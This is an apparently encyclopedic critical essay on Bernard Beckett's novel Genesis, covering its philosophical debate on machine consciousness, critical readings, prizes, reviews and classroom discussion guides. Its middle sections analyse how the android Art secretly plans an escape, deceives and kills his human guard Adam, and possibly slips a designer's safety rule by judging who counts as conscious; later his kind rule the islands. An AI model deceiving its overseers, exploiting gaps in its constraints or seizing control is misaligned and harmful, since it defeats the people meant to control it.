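Reviewers have noticed that the debate is uneven. According to Business Standard, Art keeps probing until Adam has to explain what separates man from machine. An unsigned review in the Deccan Herald goes further and calls the debate one-sided, because Beckett assumes that both speakers are "mere machines". The reviewer thinks Beckett has adopted a crude split between subjective and objective and ignored traditions, from Vedantic India to Taoist China, in which every atom of existence is conscious. On this view, Beckett didn't see how much meaning he had put into Adam's line, "I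 am the means by which the universe has come to know itself."

The reviewer is right that neither speaker considers the possibility that every atom has some consciousness. But this would not obviously help Adam, because the silicon in Art would have some too, and the question would then be which collections of atoms form a single mind.

The complaint is also wrong about Beckett's views, at least outside the novel. In a passage of *Falling for Science* that Chisholm quotes, Beckett writes that people can see themselves as "forces, chemical reactions, living entities, cultural constructs, ideas", and that none of these is truer than the others. Art could accept "ideas" and Adam could accept "living entities", but neither would agree that the other's description was just as true. The reviewer has a better case within the novel. Art has a theory and Adam has only his own experience to set against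 it, so Adam sounds as if he is losing even where the theory doesn't refute him.

### What the killing proves

The debate stops when Art kills Adam. Hale writes in the survey entry that Art wins the last round this way because he exhibits free will. Art has certainly done things that Adam's picture of a machine with ready-made replies didn't allow for. He made a plan, hid it, and worked out what Adam wanted so badly that he would trust Art to get it.

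All of this is good evidence of agency, meaning that Art pursues goals and adapts his behaviour to reach them. Hale and Puetz don't separate agency from experience, but something can have agency without experiencing anything. Poker programs bluff, and computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s, yet hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. Art is far more capable than a poker program. But his greater skill at deceiving people would show that he was conscious only if deception at that level required consciousness, and nobody in the novel argues that it does.

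Breaking the Imperative is weaker evidence than it looks. Software often does what its designer meant to forbid, usually because the designer made a mistake. William's rule was especially risky because it barred Art from harming "another conscious being" but left him to decide who was conscious. Art had spent months arguing that Adam could not prove he was conscious. If Art had come to seriously doubt that Adam was, he could have strangled him without thinking he had broken the rule. Beckett doesn't suggest that this happened, but the killing alone doesn't rule it out.

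### What the reader knows about Anax

The revelation about Anax makes Art's point about the periodic table far more persuasively than Art does, because it involves the reader. Readers who have worried with her for 140 pages have already treated her as someone with a mind, and must decide whether to change their view when they learn what she is made of. Changing it feels arbitrary, since she is as frightened as she was a page earlier.

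The ending is still not evidence that a machine could be conscious, because Beckett has stipulated that Anax has experiences. Any novelist may do this, just as Hans Christian Andersen gave experiences to a teapot. The narrator tells readers that Anax is afraid, which removes the problem that Adam and Art were arguing about. Adam could only listen to Art and watch him, and people who deal with a real machine have the same limitation.

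The ending tests whether readers have a reason for their doubts about machines. A reader who accepts every thought and feeling the narrator gives Anax, and then says she can't have had them because she is an android, needs an argument. Searle and Seth have offered some, but many readers will find that their own doubts came from habit.

Readers see Art only from outside, in Anax's holograms and the Examiners' footage, so the novel leaves open, as Adam did, whether Art was conscious in that cell. Anax's mind doesn't settle the question either, because she has something Art may have lacked when he and Adam first met.

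### Who wins

That something is the virus. The Examiners say that "Art became Adam" (Longacre, p. 142), but they don't explain what passed between Art and Adam, and critics have explained it in different ways.

Hale thinks that Adam, as he died, passed a soul to Art through the eyes. Eve's look had infected Adam with it, or had woken something already in him. Anax may pass it to Pericles, which would make the Academy's own agent a carrier. On this reading Adam wins, because he has put into Art what Art called a comforting fiction, and every attempt to remove it has failed. Anax similarly tells the Examiners that Adam's dying look was one of victory and that he released the virus deliberately.

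The order of events counts against part of this. Art had planned the escape and the deception before Adam looked at him for the last time, so that look can't have taught him to deceive or kill. Hale also writes that Adam tricked Art into the killing, while the footage shows Art tricking Adam. If Art caught anything from Adam that explains the murder, he probably caught it during their months of talk. The Examiners seem to have this in mind when, as Merrihew reports, they press Anax on whether conversation with Adam could have influenced Art.

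Puetz first reads the virus as human aggression, which Art acquired from Adam and copied into every later android. On this reading, neither Adam nor Art clearly wins. Art survives and takes the islands, but he has become the kind of creature he looked down on. The virus can't be aggression alone, however, because Anax hurts nobody, yet the Examiners consider her infected and have her killed.

Puetz's other suggestion, hope, fits Anax better. Anax keeps hoping to join the Academy when the evidence is against her, just as Adam went on hoping in his cell. Puetz takes this false hope as proof of Anax's humanity, and says the Examiners show no compassion, humour or hope. If so, Adam has won something, though hope helped to kill both him and Anax. But the Examiners do have an unpleasant sense of humour, as their joke about the Original Sin shows, and Art was joking about the periodic table well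 before Adam died. The difference between infected and healthy androids is therefore less clear than either Puetz or the Academy suggests.

Geoffrey Miles is more interested in what the cure does to the androids. In an essay on utopias that Hale quotes, he asks how long a society can last if it has to "kill off its most promising and creative members". He doesn't name a winner, but his question suggests that the society of Art's descendants may not last. The danger is greater if Art was right about evolution, because a population that destroys its mutants can't adapt. The Academy may also be breeding a more dangerous mutant. It finds carriers by their open fascination with Adam, so those who hide it are more likely to survive. Socrates, the candidate who warns Anax to be careful, may be an early example, though he too has come to the Academy.

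The virus behaves much like an Idea as Art describes it. It entered Art from outside, changed him, spread to other minds and has survived every attempt to destroy it. If the mind is an Idea, then part of Adam's mind has survived in silicon. Adam's victory would then prove Art's theory and refute Adam's own claim that no machine could hold what he is.

Anax's fear at the end of the novel could still support Adam's side of the debate. When Pericles is about to disconnect her, she feels a terror so new and intense that it "could only have come from one place", the face of a dying man (Longacre, p. 144). If she needed Adam's virus to feel it, he was right that Art's program lacked something, and the androids got it from a human being, but he was wrong if an uninfected android would have been just as frightened. The novel leaves this open because Beckett never takes the reader inside the mind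 of an android known to be free of the virus.

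## Awards, reviews and use in teaching

For about two years after Longacre published *Genesis* in 2006, it succeeded mainly in New Zealand. That changed in early 2008 at the Bologna Children's Book Fair, where publishers trade rights. According to Raote's review *Art and Adam* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, the novel set off a bidding war there, which the British publisher Quercus won with £100,000. Raote describes this as the largest sum ever paid for a young adult novel from New Zealand. Read NZ also calls the advance a record, but doesn't give the amount. The seller was probably Text Publishing of Melbourne, which says on its page for the novel that it held the rights outside New Zealand and sold Quercus those beyond Australasia.

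Quercus published a separate edition for adults, hoping to sell the book to them as well as to teenagers. Publishers Weekly lists two Quercus hardbacks, both of 185 pages, so presumably only the packaging differed. In the United States, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published the novel on 20 April 2009, and a Mariner paperback followed in May 2010. Foreign reviewers knew little about Beckett. Kirkus Reviews took *Genesis*, his eighth novel, for his first, and the Canadian magazine Maclean's joked that nobody could agree whether he had written eight or nine.

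Hale's survey entry lists translations into twelve languages, beginning with Danish in 2008. Finnish, French, German and Spanish followed in 2009, then Japanese, Korean, Polish and Turkish in 2010, Chinese and Croatian in 2011, and an Italian e-book in 2014. New Zealand Science Teacher puts the number of languages at more than 20. Hale's list may be incomplete, but the higher figure could also be a count of countries mistaken for languages, since Read NZ gives 22 countries, several of which would share a language.

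### Prizes

*Genesis* won the young adult category of the New Zealand Post Book Awards in 2007 (Creative New Zealand, 2011). It also won that year's Esther Glen Award, which the country's library association gives for children's books. Puetz records both awards. Beckett had won the same two prizes in 2005 for *Malcolm and Juliet*, so he was already an established writer in New Zealand. Storylines, a children's literature organisation, included *Genesis* in its 2007 list of notable young adult fiction.

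The novel's main foreign prize was the Prix Sorcières, which French librarians and specialist children's booksellers award. Laetitia Devaux's translation won in the teenage novels category in 2010. The short citation in *Prix Sorcières* (2010), from the librarians' association ABF, praises the use of an examination as an original way to tell a story and mentions the unexpected ending and the amount of philosophy.

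According to Text Publishing's *Genesis in the running for the Guardian children's fiction prize*, *Genesis* also made the shortlist for the Silver Inky in 2008 and the longlist for the Guardian prize in 2009. The Silver Inky is an Australian award for foreign books, and teenagers vote for the winner.

### What reviewers disagreed about

Reviewers disagreed about whether an oral examination can hold a reader's attention for a whole novel. The New Zealand blog Agnew Reading (2008) found the question-and-answer format "always tense and exciting". In his 2009 review for The Guardian, Patrick Ness, who also writes science fiction for teenagers, called the book "a daring formal experiment that may not always work dramatically" and said it sometimes felt like sitting in on a doctoral defence. But he thought the form let Beckett set out his ideas with admirable economy. The Kirkus reviewer credited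 the holograms with keeping the book from becoming too talky.

The reviewer at Kara.Reviews admired how the book is constructed but found it dull, with "too much stasis" and a heroine, Anax, who hardly changes. The reviewer suggests that the material might work better as a small-cast play. Beckett had tried it as a play before he wrote the novel. The criticism of Anax is fair for most of the examination, but in the last pages she loses her pride in her own body and her trust in her tutor within a few minutes.

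Reviewers also disagreed about how good the philosophy is. Ness thought the novel would "make smart teenagers feel very respected". Ottinger, writing for Tor, called it one of the best novels he had ever read and praised its "exciting arguments with simple, clear examples". He found the final conclusions "arguable" but didn't mind. He also attributed Plato's allegory of the cave to Aristotle, an error that a commenter corrected, so his review is better evidence that the arguments are easy to follow than that they are good.

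Kara.Reviews took the opposite view, that Beckett "only skims the surface of these ideas" and that teenagers could handle more. The criticism has some merit, because Art answers the Chinese Room by saying that the levers know, and most of the interesting work on that thought experiment concerns what to say after that answer. This may disappoint readers who know that work, but probably not a fifteen-year-old who is new to the problem.

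Tina Koenig, in The Skinny, objected instead that action films had already used the novel's ideas, citing a war between robots and humans and the threat of robots taking over the world. These ideas are familiar, but they take up little of the book, and few action films include an argument about whether a rulebook can understand Chinese. Koenig still recommended the novel for the questions it raises.

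The ending divided reviewers more sharply. Maclean's called it "eye-popping", and the Weekend Australian compared it to a blow to the head, a line the publisher uses in advertising. Kirkus thought Beckett stronger on philosophy than on plot and dismissed the final twist as "old hat", though its reviewer felt he had earned a cliché or two. Kara.Reviews found the twist uninteresting because it has no consequences. The android Republic presumably carries on as before once Anax is dead, but the reader has to reconsider everything Anax has said. Raote gives this as one reason to read the book twice, since on a second reading "you can set story aside and make the most of the author's game."

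Kirkus and Maclean's disagreed about what kind of book *Genesis* is. Kirkus read it as a statement about the consequences of neglecting the environment. The Maclean's reviewer argued that most dystopias are warnings, implying there is still time to change, whereas the disaster in *Genesis* is tragically inevitable. Maclean's seems closer to the truth, since Beckett meant the ruined world only as a way into his real subject.

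Reviewers disagreed about whether *Genesis* suits teenagers. Maclean's recommended it for "intellectually curious teens" and thought it "pretty damn good for adults too". Raote loved the book but found it hard to see how young adults would appreciate it. He thought it would suit people who like Umberto Eco, Italo Calvino or *Sophie's World*, Jostein Gaarder's novel about the history of philosophy, and suggested that younger readers come back to it later. But *Sophie's World* was written for teenagers, and the prizes for *Genesis* came mostly from people who choose books for that age group.

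### Beckett on fiction in the classroom

Beckett, who has taught teenagers since the 1990s, told New Zealand Science Teacher that young readers have an advantage with philosophical puzzles. He said adults often drop a puzzle because they have grown uncomfortable with having no solution, while the young may still believe they can solve it.

Beckett thinks science fiction is a good way to start a lesson, but only to start it. During his teacher training, someone told him that a lesson consists of "catch 'em, teach 'em, test 'em". He thinks fiction is very good at the catching, but says "It's not enough to amuse" and that the hard work of engaging with ideas, including instruction, has to follow. This fits his experience at primary school, where a teacher encouraged him to find out how a siphon works. He played with hoses and buckets and found the first steps exhilarating, but he never reached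 the right answer because pressure gradients were beyond him.

### The discussion guide as a lesson

The website Reading Group Guides has the fullest published set of discussion questions on the novel. Its guide to the US paperback contains thirteen questions, with page numbers from the US edition. The early questions, such as where else Plato's five threats to order have appeared, are mostly about politics and ethics.

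Question 5 is about Adam's decision to save Eve even though she might have been carrying the plague. Students have to decide whether empathy can be a reason to put a whole country at risk, and whether people who put it aside become less human. Students who find this easy could consider an exchange Hale reports, in which an Examiner asks Anax whether she thinks "a society wracked by plague is preferable to one wracked by indifference". Although Anax admires Adam, she answers that it is impossible to justify what he did in the circumstances. A class could then discuss whether an act is right because of its likely results or its motive.

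Question 6 is about how convincing Art's theory of the Idea is (pp. 98–99) and what it implies for humanity and for any "thinking creature". A class should first decide whether ideas spread and compete as Art describes, and then whether a mind is just another idea. For the first part, students could each choose an opinion they hold, trace where they got it, and say what they changed.

This raises the question of whether a mind depends on what it is made of. Functionalist philosophers think it doesn't. They hold that a state is a pain or a belief because of the job it does. Pain, for instance, is caused by damage to the body and makes the creature pull away. On this view, silicon could do the job as well as carbon. Students may notice that functionalists don't need Art's theory, since their argument has nothing to do with how ideas travel between people.

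For Question 7, readers return to Adam's speech about being human (p. 100), find "the essence of his argument" and say what they would add or define differently. This presupposes that Adam has an argument, which students could check by trying to write the speech as premises and a conclusion.

Adam's remark about the smell of wet grass raises the best philosophical question here, which is whether the physical facts leave out experience. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued in 1982 that they do, using the example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. He later changed his mind. Adam might welcome the example, but it also weakens his case, because if a complete physical description of a brain can leave out experience, so can a complete description of Art's circuits. Adam therefore can't conclude that Art feels nothing just because he finds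 only switches there.

Part of Question 8, on the soul, is whether "this willing ignorance" is what makes people human (p. 111). The phrase assumes Art's claim that the soul asks for ignorance in return for comfort. Students should first decide whether believing in a soul requires any ignorance. Plato gave arguments for the soul's immortality, and someone who weighs and accepts them may be wrong but isn't refusing to think.

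The guide also mentions Art's claim that the idea of the soul turns up in every system of thought, including reason and the ideas of Darwin. Darwin is an odd example, because his theory includes no survival after death. Perhaps Art means that people look for a substitute for eternity wherever they can find one. A class could test his claim by asking what would count against it. If any comforting belief counts as a version of the soul, the claim is true only because Art uses the word so broadly.

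The next question presents awareness of mortality as a key difference between human and artificial intelligence. Adam takes this position, but it is hard to reconcile with the end of the book, where Anax, an android, knows that she is about to die.

Text Publishing's *Reading Group Notes*, for the Australian edition, contain only five questions, most of them nearly identical to ones in the US guide. The one on Adam's speech (pp. 95–96 in the Text edition) differs from the US version because it begins with what makes human life different from any other life on the planet, so students have to compare Adam with animals instead of machines. Much of what Adam lists in the speech then fails to set humans apart. A dog can feel the sun on its skin and knows far more than Adam about the smell of wet grass. His imagined places and his thoughts about his own death are more likely to be unique to humans.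 A teacher could use both versions, since students who defend Adam against Art by appealing to sensation may have to give up the idea that humans are unique.

Neither set of questions covers the Chinese Room or directly addresses whether Art or Anax is conscious, so a teacher who wants to discuss machine consciousness has to add those topics.

### Who teaches the novel

Longacre produced a resource kit for teachers, in which Beckett says the novel is about things that puzzle him and adds, "I hope it puzzles you too, in a friendly sort of way". Text's kit for teachers includes extracts from the abandoned novel and the play, which would let students see how he arrived at the finished book. In July 2011 *English in Aotearoa*, the journal of New Zealand's association of English teachers, published a seven-page article by Sarah Giffney on narrative power in *Genesis*.

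There is much less evidence that particular schools set the book. One New Zealand website for Year 11 English, *90849 Show understanding of a specified aspect(s) of studied written text(s)*, has a heading for "Genesis practice essays". The website's title refers to a national assessment in which students write about a text they have studied. The heading doesn't name the author, but Beckett's novel is the most likely candidate.

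There is no clear sign that university courses in the philosophy of mind use *Genesis*. The academics who have written about it at length, such as Hale and Puetz, are mostly interested in children's literature and the classics. No one seems to have published figures on how many schools teach the novel, or a study of whether reading it improves students' understanding of the problem of consciousness.
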